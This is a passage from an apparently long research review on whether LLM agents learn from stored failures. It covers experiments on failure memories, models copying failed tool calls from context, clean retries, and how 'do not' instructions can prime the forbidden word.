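Including failed runs helped ReasoningBank, hardly changed Synapse and hurt Agent Workflow Memory. This fits their designs, since only ReasoningBank has separate instructions for failures. A system built to turn runs into procedures will turn a failed run into a procedure that doesn't work.

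The differences are small, however. The additional 3.2 points for ReasoningBank amount to about six tasks, and successes alone had already added fourteen. Bjarnason and colleagues found differences this large between single runs of an unchanged coding agent. The judge's labeling errors also make the comparison less reliable, because some failed runs probably entered the memory as successes. The experiment measured success on a stream of tasks, not how often the agent repeated a particular error.

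Kansal and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They trained 28 adapters on failed tasks from the easiest level of GAIA, then used them on 86 harder, unseen tasks. The agent solved 35 of these on its first attempt and 9 more with the stored lessons. A second attempt without lessons solved only about 2 more, so the lessons account for roughly 7 of the 9.

When the researchers limited the library to three adapters for all of GAIA, the score still rose by 16.3 points, almost as much as the 17.0 points with a separate adapter for each failure. This makes it less clear what the lessons contained, since three lessons can hardly describe a hundred different mistakes. They may hold general advice, such as giving an answer before the steps run out. The ordinary retries built into the system also account for some of the rise.

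### Failures that return despite new lessons

The evidence so far concerns averages. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a project to build a school tutor for Vietnam, counts recurring errors from a run where an agent answered 500 financial questions. After each question, a model compared the agent's answer with the correct one, diagnosed any error and updated a list of lessons, which went into the agent's prompt for the next question.

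The agent failed 142 of the 500 questions. The researchers turned the description and diagnosis of each failure into a vector and called two failures related if the cosine between their vectors was above 0.8. Of the 142 failures, 115 (81 percent) had at least one related failure later in the run, 73 had at least five and 17 had at least twenty.

These figures show that lessons didn't eliminate the errors, but not whether they reduced them. To find out, the researchers would need to run the same 500 questions without lessons. If the agent had failed 250 questions without them, the lessons would have prevented 108 failures. If it had failed 142, the lessons would not have reduced failures. In either case, 81 percent of the 142 failures that occurred with lessons could have been followed by related ones.

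The percentage also depends on how easily two failures count as related. All the questions are about finance, and a model wrote all the diagnoses, so many of them may sound alike even though the errors are different. Suppose that any two failures had just a 4 percent chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others. The first failure has 141 later failures that could match it, the second 140, and so on. Averaged over all of them, the expected share with at least one later match is

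1 − (1 − 0.96¹⁴²) / (142 × 0.04) ≈ 0.82

So coincidence alone could produce the headline figure, but not the 17 failures that were each followed by twenty or more related ones. At that rate, we would expect fewer than six related failures to follow even the first one. Some kinds of error, or at least of diagnosis, therefore kept recurring as the list of lessons grew.

A longer list can also do harm by itself. On another financial benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues studied an agent whose lesson writer could add entries but never change or remove them. The share of correct labels on held-out questions peaked at 57 percent after 150 training steps. After 1,000 steps, the list had 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens, and 7 percent of the labels were correct. The checker could not extract an answer in 359 of 500 cases, up from 88 at the peak. The researchers suspect that irrelevant and competing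 rules made the task instructions harder to follow.

This complicates Zhang and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.4 did better when it could only add lessons than when it could rewrite old ones. Adding without deleting preserves good lessons, but if the whole list goes into every prompt, the agent eventually has to find its instructions among hundreds of rules.

The team's remedy lets the lesson writer merge, correct and delete entries, and shows it up to five similar earlier failures whenever it diagnoses a new one. Compared with the list that only grows, the remedy raised accuracy on new test questions from 70.0 to 80.5 percent on the benchmark with the recurring errors and from 53.6 to 59.7 percent on the other. Most of the improvement came without the failure memory, because the ability to merge entries was enough to reach 78.0 and 60.0 percent. The published tables omit the agent's score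 before it had any lessons, so they don't show whether either way of keeping lessons beats having none. All of these results come from single runs of a small model.

### Further from the original task

A lesson becomes less useful, and can become harmful, as new tasks become less similar to the one that produced it. Kansal and colleagues loaded the least similar adapter for each GAIA task that the agent had failed. The agent then solved 9.6 percent of those tasks, fewer than it solved on a second attempt with no adapter.

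For text memories, a smaller step is enough to make the benefit unreliable. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, studied questions that have no valid answer, for instance because they contain a false premise or ask about something that doesn't exist. The agent can search Wikipedia and should decline, correct the premise or ask for clarification. Each dataset also contains ordinary questions, on which declining is a mistake. The researchers combine the two in one score:

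joint score = 0.7 × accuracy on answerable questions + 0.3 × share of acceptable responses to unanswerable ones

In one study, researchers built memories from 200 questions with each of four existing methods, including ExpeL and Agent Workflow Memory, and tested them on 400 new questions with two large open models. On new questions from the same dataset, memory improved the joint score in 9 of 16 combinations of method, model and dataset. On questions from a different dataset, it improved the score in 17 of 32 combinations, with changes between −3.4 and +4.0 points.

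Which datasets the memories were transferred between mattered more than the method. Memories from a dataset called KUQ lowered the score on one called UAQFact in seven of eight cases, while memories from UAQFact raised the score on a third dataset in all eight. Both transfers involve the same kind of task, so a designer could not have predicted from the task which one would work.

The memories mainly made the agent more cautious. With DeepSeek-V3.2, memory from the same dataset raised the share of acceptable responses to unanswerable questions by 11.3 points on average, as the agent less often repeated its old mistake of inventing answers. It also lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 2.1 points. With Qwen3-235B, the gain was only 2.9 points and the loss was 2.5, and the joint score fell.

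A stronger model may avoid this trade-off. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the three memory methods tested raised each of the two figures by about 3 points on average.

### Learning from successes or from failures

Tan and colleagues also compared memories built from successful runs only, from failed runs only and from both. They wrote up each run in three formats: a summary of the run with its search steps and main finding, a one-sentence principle, and a list of three to six tips. For a failed run, the principle was a warning about what to avoid.

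Failed and successful runs were not equally common, so the researchers repeated the experiment with equal numbers of each. Each table cell gives the joint score on KUQ with successes only, then with failures only.

| Format | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2, equal numbers | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 47.8 / 43.8 | 51.9 / 43.6 | 48.4 / 39.5 | 42.8 / 39.9 |
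| Principle | 43.5 / 46.9 | 46.4 / 44.9 | 39.2 / 41.0 | 40.9 / 43.1 |
| Tips | 42.9 / 43.2 | 43.0 / 42.9 | 41.8 / 39.7 | 40.0 / 40.9 |
| No memory | 41.6 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Only the result for summaries is consistent. Summaries of successful runs beat summaries of failed runs in all four comparisons, by 2.9 to 8.8 points. A mix of the two always scored in between, so adding failures to successes made the memory worse. With Qwen3-235B, the agent scored lower with summaries of failed runs than with no memory.

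Principles drawn from failures scored higher than those drawn from successes in three of the four comparisons, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 the order reversed once the numbers were equal. Scores typically varied by one to four points between repeated runs, so the evidence for failure-based principles is weak. The results for tips show no pattern. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the best single format was a workflow, a titled procedure drawn only from successful runs, which scored 53.4. With Qwen3-235B, the workflow scored 44.4, below the 48.4 for summaries of successful runs.

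The task probably explains part of this. When an agent correctly handles an unanswerable question, the summary contains an example of declining, but when it fails, the summary contains an invented answer. A one-sentence warning leaves that answer out. ReasoningBank's gain from failures is consistent with this explanation, since that method also replaces the failed run with a statement of what to do instead.

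Memories of failures may be more useful for other kinds of task. In *MAGE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a system with one store for the agent's own correct reasoning and another for corrections of its errors, with each correction written by a stronger model as a worked example. For each question, the system retrieves memories from both stores, but only those of the same task type. It retrieves mostly successes for short questions and mostly corrections for questions with long supporting texts.

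MAGE's stores of successes and corrections complemented each other across nine benchmarks, from school mathematics to web navigation and a survival game. Successes helped most on tasks where one pattern of reasoning solves many questions, while corrections helped more on tasks that combine several steps or require interaction with an environment. This fits WikiTrace's results on the crafting puzzles and science experiments, where lessons from failures were more useful than lessons from successes.

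A correction in MAGE contains more information than most failure memories, though, because a stronger model has worked out the right reasoning. ReasoningBank's lesson writer has to infer that reasoning from a failed run without the answer. MAGE's results therefore don't show that an agent can learn as much from its failures alone.

MAGE never deletes a stored success or correction, and Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for that choice. Let Y be the correct answer to a question drawn from a fixed set of tasks, and Kₖ the store after round k. Then

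I(Y; Kₖ) ≤ I(Y; Kₖ₊₁)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A store that only grows can't lose information about the answers. But the inequality covers only what the store contains, and the researchers say experiments must determine whether the model can use it. The financial agent's list of 919 lessons also only grew, and the agent's accuracy collapsed. MAGE limits that risk by retrieving a few memories for each question instead of inserting the whole store.

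The difference between kinds of task has a plausible explanation. In a school mathematics problem, a worked solution to a similar problem supplies most of what the model needs, and a record of one wrong approach rules out little. In an interactive environment, the agent discovers some of the rules only by breaking them. If the shop's agent had happened to write the year first in every refund request, its successful runs would include a working format but no evidence that the tool rejects others.

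## Why a failed attempt shown in full invites the same error

The failure record from the refund attempt contains a call and the message "error: invalid date". The message is a reason for the model to write something else, but the call is also an example of what a refund call looks like, which is a reason to write it again.

Language models copy from their context because copying is usually right. A file name, an order number or a variable in a program has to be repeated exactly. Components called induction heads find an earlier place in the context where the current token occurred and raise the probability of whatever followed it there. If the context contains `date="25-03-2026"` and the model has just written `date="`, these components favour 25, whether or not the earlier call worked.

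### Corrective gain

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured which of the two signals has more influence on small models. The study tested six models from four families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in two environments. In one, the models call tools in a simulated office. In the other, three of the models repair short Python programs and see the interpreter's real output.

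Each test item freezes an agent just before a step. Gumaan took the correct call for that step and damaged it by a fixed rule, for instance by dropping a required argument or writing a date the way people write it. All the models therefore faced the same mistakes. The program then computed how probable each model found the damaged call, once before the attempt and once after the harness had added the call and its error message to the context. The difference is the corrective gain:

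G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C ⊕ a ⊕ o_fail)

Here a is the failed call, C is the context before it, o_fail is the error message, and P(a | C) is the probability that the model writes a after reading C. If the record works as intended, the failed call becomes less probable and G is positive.

G was negative for every model in both environments. On tool calls it averaged −17.38 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), or −1.03 per token of the call. A change of 1.03 in the logarithm multiplies the probability by e^1.03, or 2.8. Gumaan calls this a factor of 2.8 in the odds of each token, though it is a ratio of probabilities, not odds. The factor is also an average. A token that already had a 60 percent chance can't become 2.8 times as likely, so the unlikely tokens must have risen by more.

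Over a whole call the factors multiply to about 35 million, which is possible because any exact string is very improbable to begin with. A measure that is easier to interpret is the failed call's share of the probability when compared with the correct call and two other wrong ones. That share rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Gumaan also checked whether a model that always picks its most probable next token (greedy decoding) would reproduce the failed call exactly. It never did so before the failure, but did so on an average of 19 percent of items afterwards. The rate varied by model, from 43 percent in the smallest to zero in two of the others.

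The planted mistakes probably exaggerate the rise in probability, because the models had not made these errors and were unlikely to make them beforehand. A call that an agent has just written on its own was already likely, so its probability has less room to rise.

### The copying term and the meaning term

A negative gain could mean that the model doesn't understand the error message, or that it understands the message but copies anyway. To separate the two, Gumaan also scored the call after a neutral reply, such as "Call recorded", which reveals neither success nor failure. With o_neutral for that reply, the two terms are:

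copying = log P(a | C ⊕ a ⊕ o_neutral) − log P(a | C)

meaning = log P(a | C ⊕ a ⊕ o_fail) − log P(a | C ⊕ a ⊕ o_neutral)

In the sum, the expression with the neutral reply cancels, which leaves log P(a | C ⊕ a ⊕ o_fail) − log P(a | C). That is G with its sign reversed, so

−G = copying + meaning

On tool calls, the copying term averaged 14.5 of 17.4 nats, or 83 percent. The meaning term should be negative, because an error message should make the failed call less likely, but it was +2.8. The message made the call more likely, perhaps because it repeats the names of the tool and the argument. On program repair, the meaning term was negative but tiny. In one model, the interpreter's message lowered the log-probability of the faulty program by 0.67 nats, while having the program in the prompt raised it by 71.

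Gumaan tried wording the error message as a bare error category and as a long explanation that named the correct argument, and neither had a measurable effect. Quoting the failed call again inside the error message, as Python's error reports do by default, added 0.7 nats. A second failure with the same call added 3.3 nats, so an agent that is already repeating itself becomes more likely to keep doing so.

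In a control where the transcript contained a different wrong call with its own error message, the scored call's log-probability rose by about 5 nats, compared with roughly 19 when the transcript contained the scored call itself, in the two models tested. Most of the increase therefore came from showing the exact call. When a memory comes from another task, such as an earlier refund request, an exact repeat would make no sense because the new request has a different order number. The day-first date could still carry over, but this experiment didn't isolate its effect.

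### Four remedies in the harness

If copying causes the repeated errors, a harness should prevent more of them by changing what text the model sees or may write than by improving the message. Gumaan tested this by letting Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 office tasks, with at most six steps each.

| After a failed call, the harness | Tasks solved (of 24) | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failed call | Runs that end in a loop |
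|---|---|---|---|
| keeps the call and the error message | 10 | 31% | 29% |
| does the same, with a standing instruction not to repeat failed calls | 14 | 24% | 17% |
| replaces the call with a description of the failure | 8 | 16% | 8% |
| keeps the call, but blocks the model from writing it again | 10 | 8% | 12% |
| deletes the failed step | 8 | 80% | 67% |

The description that replaces the failed call is a line such as "attempt 1 failed: create_event, an argument was badly formatted". The harness fills it in from the type of error, so no model has to guess the cause. Across all six models, using it removed 76 percent of the rise in log-probability on tool calls, and on program repair it turned the gain positive. The benefit came from leaving the call out, since the bare notice "attempt 1 failed" worked at least as well as the full description in the two models where Gumaan tried it.

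However, such a description can leave out what the agent needs. In the refund example, the tool never explained why it rejected the date, so the harness could report only the rejection. Without the failed call in its prompt, the agent wouldn't know that it had tried the day-first format, and it might choose that format again based on the customer's wording.

To block a failed call, the harness sets the probability of the call's last token to zero whenever the model has written the rest of it. In one run this stopped the model from repeating a faulty `write_file` call five times, but the model then added pieces of the error message to the same call as an extra argument. Blocking also assumes that a call that failed once will fail again, which is wrong for a tool that timed out. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), tools failed at random 15 percent of the time, so the right response was to repeat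 a failed call immediately. Claude Sonnet 5 did this in 71.8 percent of cases, while GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, never did.

None of the remedies that reduced copying helped the agent solve more tasks. The instruction did help, but it barely changed the probability of repeating a call in the other test, so its benefit may have come from something else, such as making the agent more careful in general. The success figures are weak evidence either way because they come from one very small model and 24 tasks. In 18 percent of its actions, the agent wrote prose where the harness expected a tool call, a problem that rearranging the transcript will not fix.

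### Wrong drafts on harder problems

Gumaan's largest model is about seventy times smaller than GPT-OSS-120B, and the copying term shrank as models grew. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on problems that take long reasoning. The paper uses "contextual drag" to mean that a model shown an earlier failed attempt at the same problem becomes less accurate, and its new answer tends to resemble that attempt. The researchers ran 11 models on eight tasks: four mathematics competitions, two sets of general and scientific questions, one set of questions about short programs, and a number puzzle called Game of 24. They ran GPT-5 and Google's two Gemini models only on the mathematics because of the cost.

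The choice of problems affects how to read the results. The researchers first had the eight open-weight models attempt every problem without a draft. For each task they took the three best models and kept only the problems on which those models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. That left 60 of the 120 competition problems. The wrong answers became the drafts. Each model then attempted each problem 16 times with no draft, with one wrong draft and with two. In the prompt, the researchers asked it to check each draft step by step, give a verdict and write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas.

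A problem that models always solve supplies no wrong drafts, and on one that they never solve there is no accuracy to lose. The selected problems are thus the ones where a failed attempt can do most harm. They also suit the question of failure memories, since an agent has a failure to store only where it has failed. But the loss over a whole competition would be smaller than these averages over the four sets of selected problems:

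| Percent correct | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 83.1 | 82.8 |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1 | 61.6 | 57.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 | 46.8 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1 | 36.2 | 35.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7 | 17.5 | 21.1 |

GPT-OSS-20B lost about two thirds of its accuracy, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about three points. But the drafts all came from the open models, so GPT-5 had to reject weaker models' errors on problems it mostly solves. Its own errors might be harder for it to reject, and the experiment didn't test that.

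The instruction to check the draft also seems to have caused much of GPT-OSS-20B's drop in score. With the same wrong draft in the prompt but without that instruction, the model scored 40.1 instead of 17.5. GPT-OSS-120B also improved, from 46.8 to 53.0, while Nemotron-32B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. GPT-OSS-20B still lost ten points without the instruction, which is a large loss but only about a third of what it lost with it.

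Strong models can do much worse when the conversation contains a wrong answer that nobody has pointed out. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong answer as the model's own earlier reply and had the user repeat the question without comment. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38 percent of their performance on spatial problems and 40 percent on coding. The models had an example to copy and no sign that it was wrong, whereas a failure memory normally at least labels the attempt as a failure.

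No experiment that puts a failed attempt into the prompt includes a model released since mid-2026. *ScrambleToolBench* comes closest, and its result for Claude Sonnet 5 suggests that newer models can tell a random failure from a faulty call, but it doesn't measure whether they copy faulty calls.

### How close a new answer stays to the draft

A long, confusing prompt could also lower accuracy, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show that the model followed the draft. Cheng and colleagues therefore measured how closely the model's answers resembled the draft. They used Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷, using each once, to make 24.

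Any such answer can be written as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and an operation at each fork. The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels one number or operation. In a made-up example, the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the wrong draft is (1 + 2 + 4) × 3, which makes 21.

| New answer | Result | Changes to the draft's tree | Distance |
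|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 | 24 | 4 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4 | 2 |
| (1 + 3 + 4) × 2 | 16 | 2 becomes 3, 3 becomes 2 | 2 |
| 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 | 24 | both additions become ×, 4 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4 | 4 |

The first two answers keep the draft's plan of adding three numbers and multiplying by the fourth, while the third drops it. Only one of the first two is right, so the distance measures how closely an answer resembles the draft, not how good it is.

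Across models, answers were closer to a wrong draft when the model had seen it than when it had not. The gap remained when the researchers removed the instruction that allowed models to reuse sound ideas, so that instruction alone does not explain it. On the same puzzles, accuracy fell from 79.5 to 56.7 percent for Nemotron-32B and from 78.3 to 41.6 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. The models therefore probably kept parts of the draft's plan when they should have abandoned it.

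### Labels, rewriting and retraining

The drafts in the main experiment were not labeled as wrong, so the models had to work that out themselves. Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time stating several times in the prompt, in capital letters, that the draft was incorrect and instructing the model not to copy its final answer.

They also tried two ways of cleaning up the draft before the final attempt. In the first, the model revises the draft and then solves the problem with the revised version in view. In the second, the model writes a general strategy without looking at the draft, uses that strategy to pick out the draft's useful steps, and sees only those steps when it solves the problem. These are the averages over the same four competitions, with one wrong draft:

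| Percent correct | No draft | Unlabelled draft | Draft labelled wrong | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1 | 61.6 | 70.7 | 71.1 | 81.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 | 46.8 | 31.3 | 68.5 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1 | 36.2 | 44.1 | 43.5 | 49.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7 | 17.5 | 18.9 | 53.3 | 44.4 |

The label recovered more than half of the loss for Nemotron-32B and about half for Qwen3-32B. It did almost nothing for GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-120B scored lower with the label than without it. The effect therefore depends on the model, so a developer can't assume that labeling a stored attempt as failed makes it safe to show.

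Finding the error is not always enough either. In runs where the model had correctly judged the draft wrong, Nemotron-32B averaged 81.5 percent, better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B averaged only 30.5 percent. Even Nemotron's score probably overstates the benefit of finding the error, because a model is more likely to find it in runs where it already understands the problem.

Rewriting restored most of the lost accuracy in these four competitions and sometimes raised it above the no-draft score. The rewriting methods had an advantage, though, because they gave the model two or three passes at the problem, while the no-draft baseline gave it one. The revised drafts did badly outside mathematics. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 57.6 percent with no draft, 34.2 with the wrong draft and 27.0 after revising it. The filtered version, which starts from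 a strategy that the draft hasn't influenced, scored 58.4.

Retraining helped less. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 worked examples. Half showed a wrong draft, identified its error, and then solved the problem from scratch. The other half showed a correct draft and reused its answer. With one wrong draft, the model's average on the four competitions rose from 17.7 to 27.1 percent, still far below the 50.7 percent it had scored with no draft. With a correct draft, the average fell from 73.4 to 48.4 percent. The retrained model had largely stopped benefiting from correct drafts, so an agent with a memory that was retrained this way would ignore useful records along with harmful ones.

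### Starting again from a clean context

An alternative is to delete the failed attempt before retrying, which *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) supports with a mathematical model. In the model, a task requires T correct tool calls in a row. Each call has error rate ε₀ in a clean context and a higher rate ε₁ when the context contains a failed attempt, so the chance of success is (1 − ε₀)^T with a clean context and (1 − ε₁)^T with a failed attempt in it. According to Gumaan's summary, ε₁ is 7.1 times ε₀ in the model's best fit to results on real software bugs. With ten calls and a hypothetical clean error rate of 2 percent, a failed attempt in the context would lower the chance of success from 82 to 22 percent.

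Yet deleting the failed step was the worst of Gumaan's remedies, with 80 percent of failed calls repeating an earlier one. The models' decoding methods explain the conflict. Gumaan used greedy decoding, which is deterministic, so deleting the failure restores the context that led to it and the model writes the same call again. A model that samples, choosing among likely tokens at random in proportion to their probability, can write a different call from the same context.

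*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested the sampled case on 378 short programming tasks, using Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes and allowing up to eight retries after a failed first attempt. Each retry started from either the original prompt alone or that prompt plus the failed program. Some retries with the failed program also included the test output, and some of those added an instruction to diagnose the failure first.

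| Percent of tasks solved | Fresh attempts | Failed program and a notice that it is wrong | Failed program and test output | The same, with a written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

In the two smaller models, fresh attempts did better than retries with the failed program in view, and in the largest they did equally well. When the failed program was in view, 33 to 68 percent of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14 percent of fresh ones. Adding the test output to the bare notice of failure made no measurable difference, much as the error message added little in Gumaan's decomposition. Verma also found that with greedy decoding, every fresh retry returned the same program, character for character.

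The smallest model gained more from fresh retries than from retries that included test output. It solved 56.6 percent of the tasks at the first attempt and 68.8 percent with retries that included test output, a gain of 12.2 points. Fresh retries, the rerun baseline, gained 18.3 points. Without that baseline, the 12.2-point gain would look like learning from failure.

The penalty for showing the failed program shrank as the models got better, from 13.8 points for the weakest model Verma tried to 1.9 for the best. According to Verma, models of every size stick to their first attempt about equally strongly, but a better model's failed attempt is a better starting point. Putting solutions to other tasks in the prompt made no measurable difference, so the harm came from the model's own failed attempt at the same task rather than from the extra text.

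A fresh attempt is useful only if the model sometimes succeeds. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models worked through 280 chains of 20 coding requests. Each model completed 38 to 67 percent of the chains on its first attempt, and 60 to 84 percent at least once in eight independent attempts. On 19 of the chains, every model failed every attempt. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), one model failed every long multiplication in base 7 in each of 32 attempts. Such an agent needs information that its own attempts don't supply. If the shop's agent nearly always copies the date as the customer wrote it, a clean restart will nearly always repeat the error, with or without sampling.

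Retry statistics can also exaggerate the harm of a failed attempt in the context, because the tasks that get retried tend to be harder. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90 percent chance of success at every attempt, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance. First attempts succeed 50 percent of the time. But nine in ten of the failures are on hard tasks, so a second attempt succeeds only 18 percent of the time, even without the first in the context. *RetryRoute* (2026) reports this pattern in image editing, where independent retries succeeded 17 to 53 percent as often as first tries. The model in *Why Retrying Fails* has no term for task difficulty, so part of its factor of 7.1 may come from hard tasks rather than from failed attempts in the context. Verma's comparison avoids the problem because both kinds of retry start from the same failed tasks.

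### Wrong answers beside right ones

Wrong answers in the prompt can also help a model. In *No Need for Explanations*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight example math questions, then asked them to solve a new question, judge whether a given answer was right, or correct a wrong one. Each example had either a correct worked answer, a wrong answer followed by the correct one, or a wrong answer followed by an explanation of the error and then the correct answer.

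Across all combinations of model, task and dataset, prompts that paired wrong answers with right ones beat right answers alone in 85 percent of cases, and beat prompts that explained the errors in 88 percent. The average gains were small. On new questions, the pairs added 1.6 points of accuracy over right answers alone and 1.9 over the explained errors. When the task was to correct a wrong answer, they added 4.4 and 2.2 points. Prompt length doesn't account for the gain, because the pairs also beat a prompt of about the same length, with fourteen correct examples, in more than 80 percent of cases.

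This experiment differs from the others in two ways that reduce the danger of copying. Each wrong answer belongs to a different question from the one the model has to solve, so repeating it would make no sense. The right answer also follows immediately, so a model that continues the pattern ends on a correct solution. The experiment did not test wrong answers alone, which is what most failure records contain, and it covers only mathematics and old models. Its result still fits Tan and colleagues' finding that summaries of failed runs, which offer no good answer to copy, did worse than summaries of successes.

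For the shop, the pairs suggest waiting before storing the failure. If the agent later finds that the refund tool accepts 2026-03-25, the harness can store the rejected and accepted calls together. The model then has a working call to copy, and it can compare the two calls to see which part of the first was wrong.

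## What models do when told not to do something

A preventive rule keeps the failed attempt out of the prompt, so the agent has no faulty call to copy. But the rule "never write dates day-first" still mentions day-first dates, and language models learn from their training text that something just mentioned is more likely to come up again. Naming the forbidden thing therefore makes it more likely, and the rule works only if the word "never" lowers that likelihood by more than the mention raises it.

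Psychologists know a similar effect in people, who tend to think of a white bear when told not to. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, gave the version for language models its name, the Pink Elephant Problem. One of their examples is a chatbot that advises on British universities and must not bring up American ones. They built conversations likely to lead to a forbidden topic and counted how often each model mentioned it:

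| Percent of replies that mention the topic | No instruction | Told to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33 | 36 |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34 | 34 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 33 | 13 |
| OpenHermes-13B after extra training | 34 | 15 |

The instruction had no effect on the two OpenHermes models and helped GPT-4 a lot. The researchers did the extra training with pairs of replies, one that mentioned the forbidden topic and a revision that didn't. The test topics differed from the training topics, so the model had learned to obey this kind of instruction in general. How well a model follows a prohibition thus depends heavily on its training, and results from old or small models may not carry over to new ones.

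That caution applies to *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine open models. Most of them gave a forbidden word a higher probability shortly after the instruction not to mention it than after a long stretch of further text, and the effect was strongest when the text in between was about a related subject. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect. But several of the nine, such as GPT-2 Small, were never trained to follow instructions, and the main comparison can't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of having just mentioned it.

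### The pull toward a forbidden word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured how likely a model was to produce a word, and how much an instruction not to use that word changed the likelihood. The experiments used one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 2,500 questions that each have one expected answer. Some ask for facts ("The capital of France is ___"), some ask for the last word of an idiom, and some are invented sentences with a gap. The prompt asks for exactly one English word. A second version adds an instruction not to use the expected word, such as "Paris", anywhere in the answer.

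Rana calls the word's probability in the first version its semantic pressure:

P₀ = Σ P(v) × P(the word ends after v)

The sum runs over the spellings v of the word, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", with and without a space in front. The second factor excludes longer words such as "Parisian". P₁ is the same quantity with the instruction in the prompt, and P₀ − P₁ is how much the instruction lowers the word's probability.

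The model answered each question 16 times with the instruction in place, which gave 40,000 answers:

| Probability of the word without the instruction | Questions | Answers that use it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| under 20% | 1,004 | 5% |
| 20 to 40% | 165 | 14% |
| 40 to 60% | 146 | 21% |
| 60 to 80% | 282 | 22% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 44% |

A fitted curve summarises the trend:

violation rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

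The curve predicts a failure rate of 5 percent when the model would almost never have used the word and 45 percent when it would always have used it. Individual questions vary widely around the curve, so it predicts the failure rate much better for a group of questions than for a single one.

The instruction lowered the probability of the forbidden word most when the word was already likely, though it also failed most often on those words. For words with a probability of 80 percent or more, it lowered the probability by 90 points on the questions where the model complied and by 19 where it didn't, an average of about 56 points. For words under 20 percent, it lowered the probability by 2 points on the 942 questions where the model complied and raised it by 41 on the 62 where it didn't, an average rise of less than one point. In this model, forbidding an unlikely word had no benefit on average,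 and in a few cases it put the word into the answer.

This matters for failure memories because a single failure is weak evidence of how often a mistake occurs. Suppose the shop's agent writes the date day-first in one refund request out of fifty. A rule against this can prevent very little, and if the agent behaves like Rana's model, the rule will occasionally cause the error. If the agent copies the customer's format nearly every time, the rule could prevent many errors but will also fail often. A developer could tell the two cases apart by running the task again a few times without the rule before storing the rule.

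### Inside the model

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and the one Rana studied has 28. In each layer, a part called attention brings in information from other places in the text, and then a feed-forward network processes each place separately. Rana converted the model's internal state after every layer into word probabilities, as if the model had to answer at that point.

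In the first 22 layers, the forbidden word had almost no probability, with or without the instruction. The difference between complying and failing appeared in the last six layers. Among words with a probability of 80 percent or more, the probability without the instruction reached 93 percent on questions where the model would later comply and 94 percent on questions where it would later fail. With the instruction, it ended at 22 percent where the model complied and 86 percent where it failed.

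In the last layer, the feed-forward network raised the forbidden word's raw score, which the model turns into a probability, and attention lowered it. When the model failed, the feed-forward network raised the score more than when it succeeded (12.4 against 9.7), and attention lowered it less (0.8 against 1.2).

To test whether these late layers cause the outcome, Rana ran the model with the instruction but replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from the run without the instruction. Replacing the state in early layers changed nothing. On questions where the model had complied, replacing it in the last layer removed the instruction's effect and raised the forbidden word's probability by 38 points. On questions where the model had failed, replacing it in the late layers lowered that probability by up to 15 points, because the instruction had been raising it.

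The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of failures, but it also did so in 93 percent of successes, so this attention pattern does not explain the failures. The paper's first version had not measured the rate among successes.

### Three kinds of failure

The model's single most likely answer contained the forbidden word on 624 of the 2,500 questions. Rana sorts these failures by what the instruction did to the word's probability:

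- In 170 cases (27 percent), it raised the probability. Rana calls this priming.
- In 249 cases (40 percent), it lowered the probability by more than 10 points, but not by enough. Rana calls this override.
- In the other 205, it changed little.

Priming also occurred in 13 percent of the successes, or about 240 questions. Naming the word raised its probability on roughly 16 percent of all questions, but the model still avoided the word on most of those. The larger problem was that the instruction had too weak an effect. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes the same weakness in other models. A negation in the prompt shifted their probabilities in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer.

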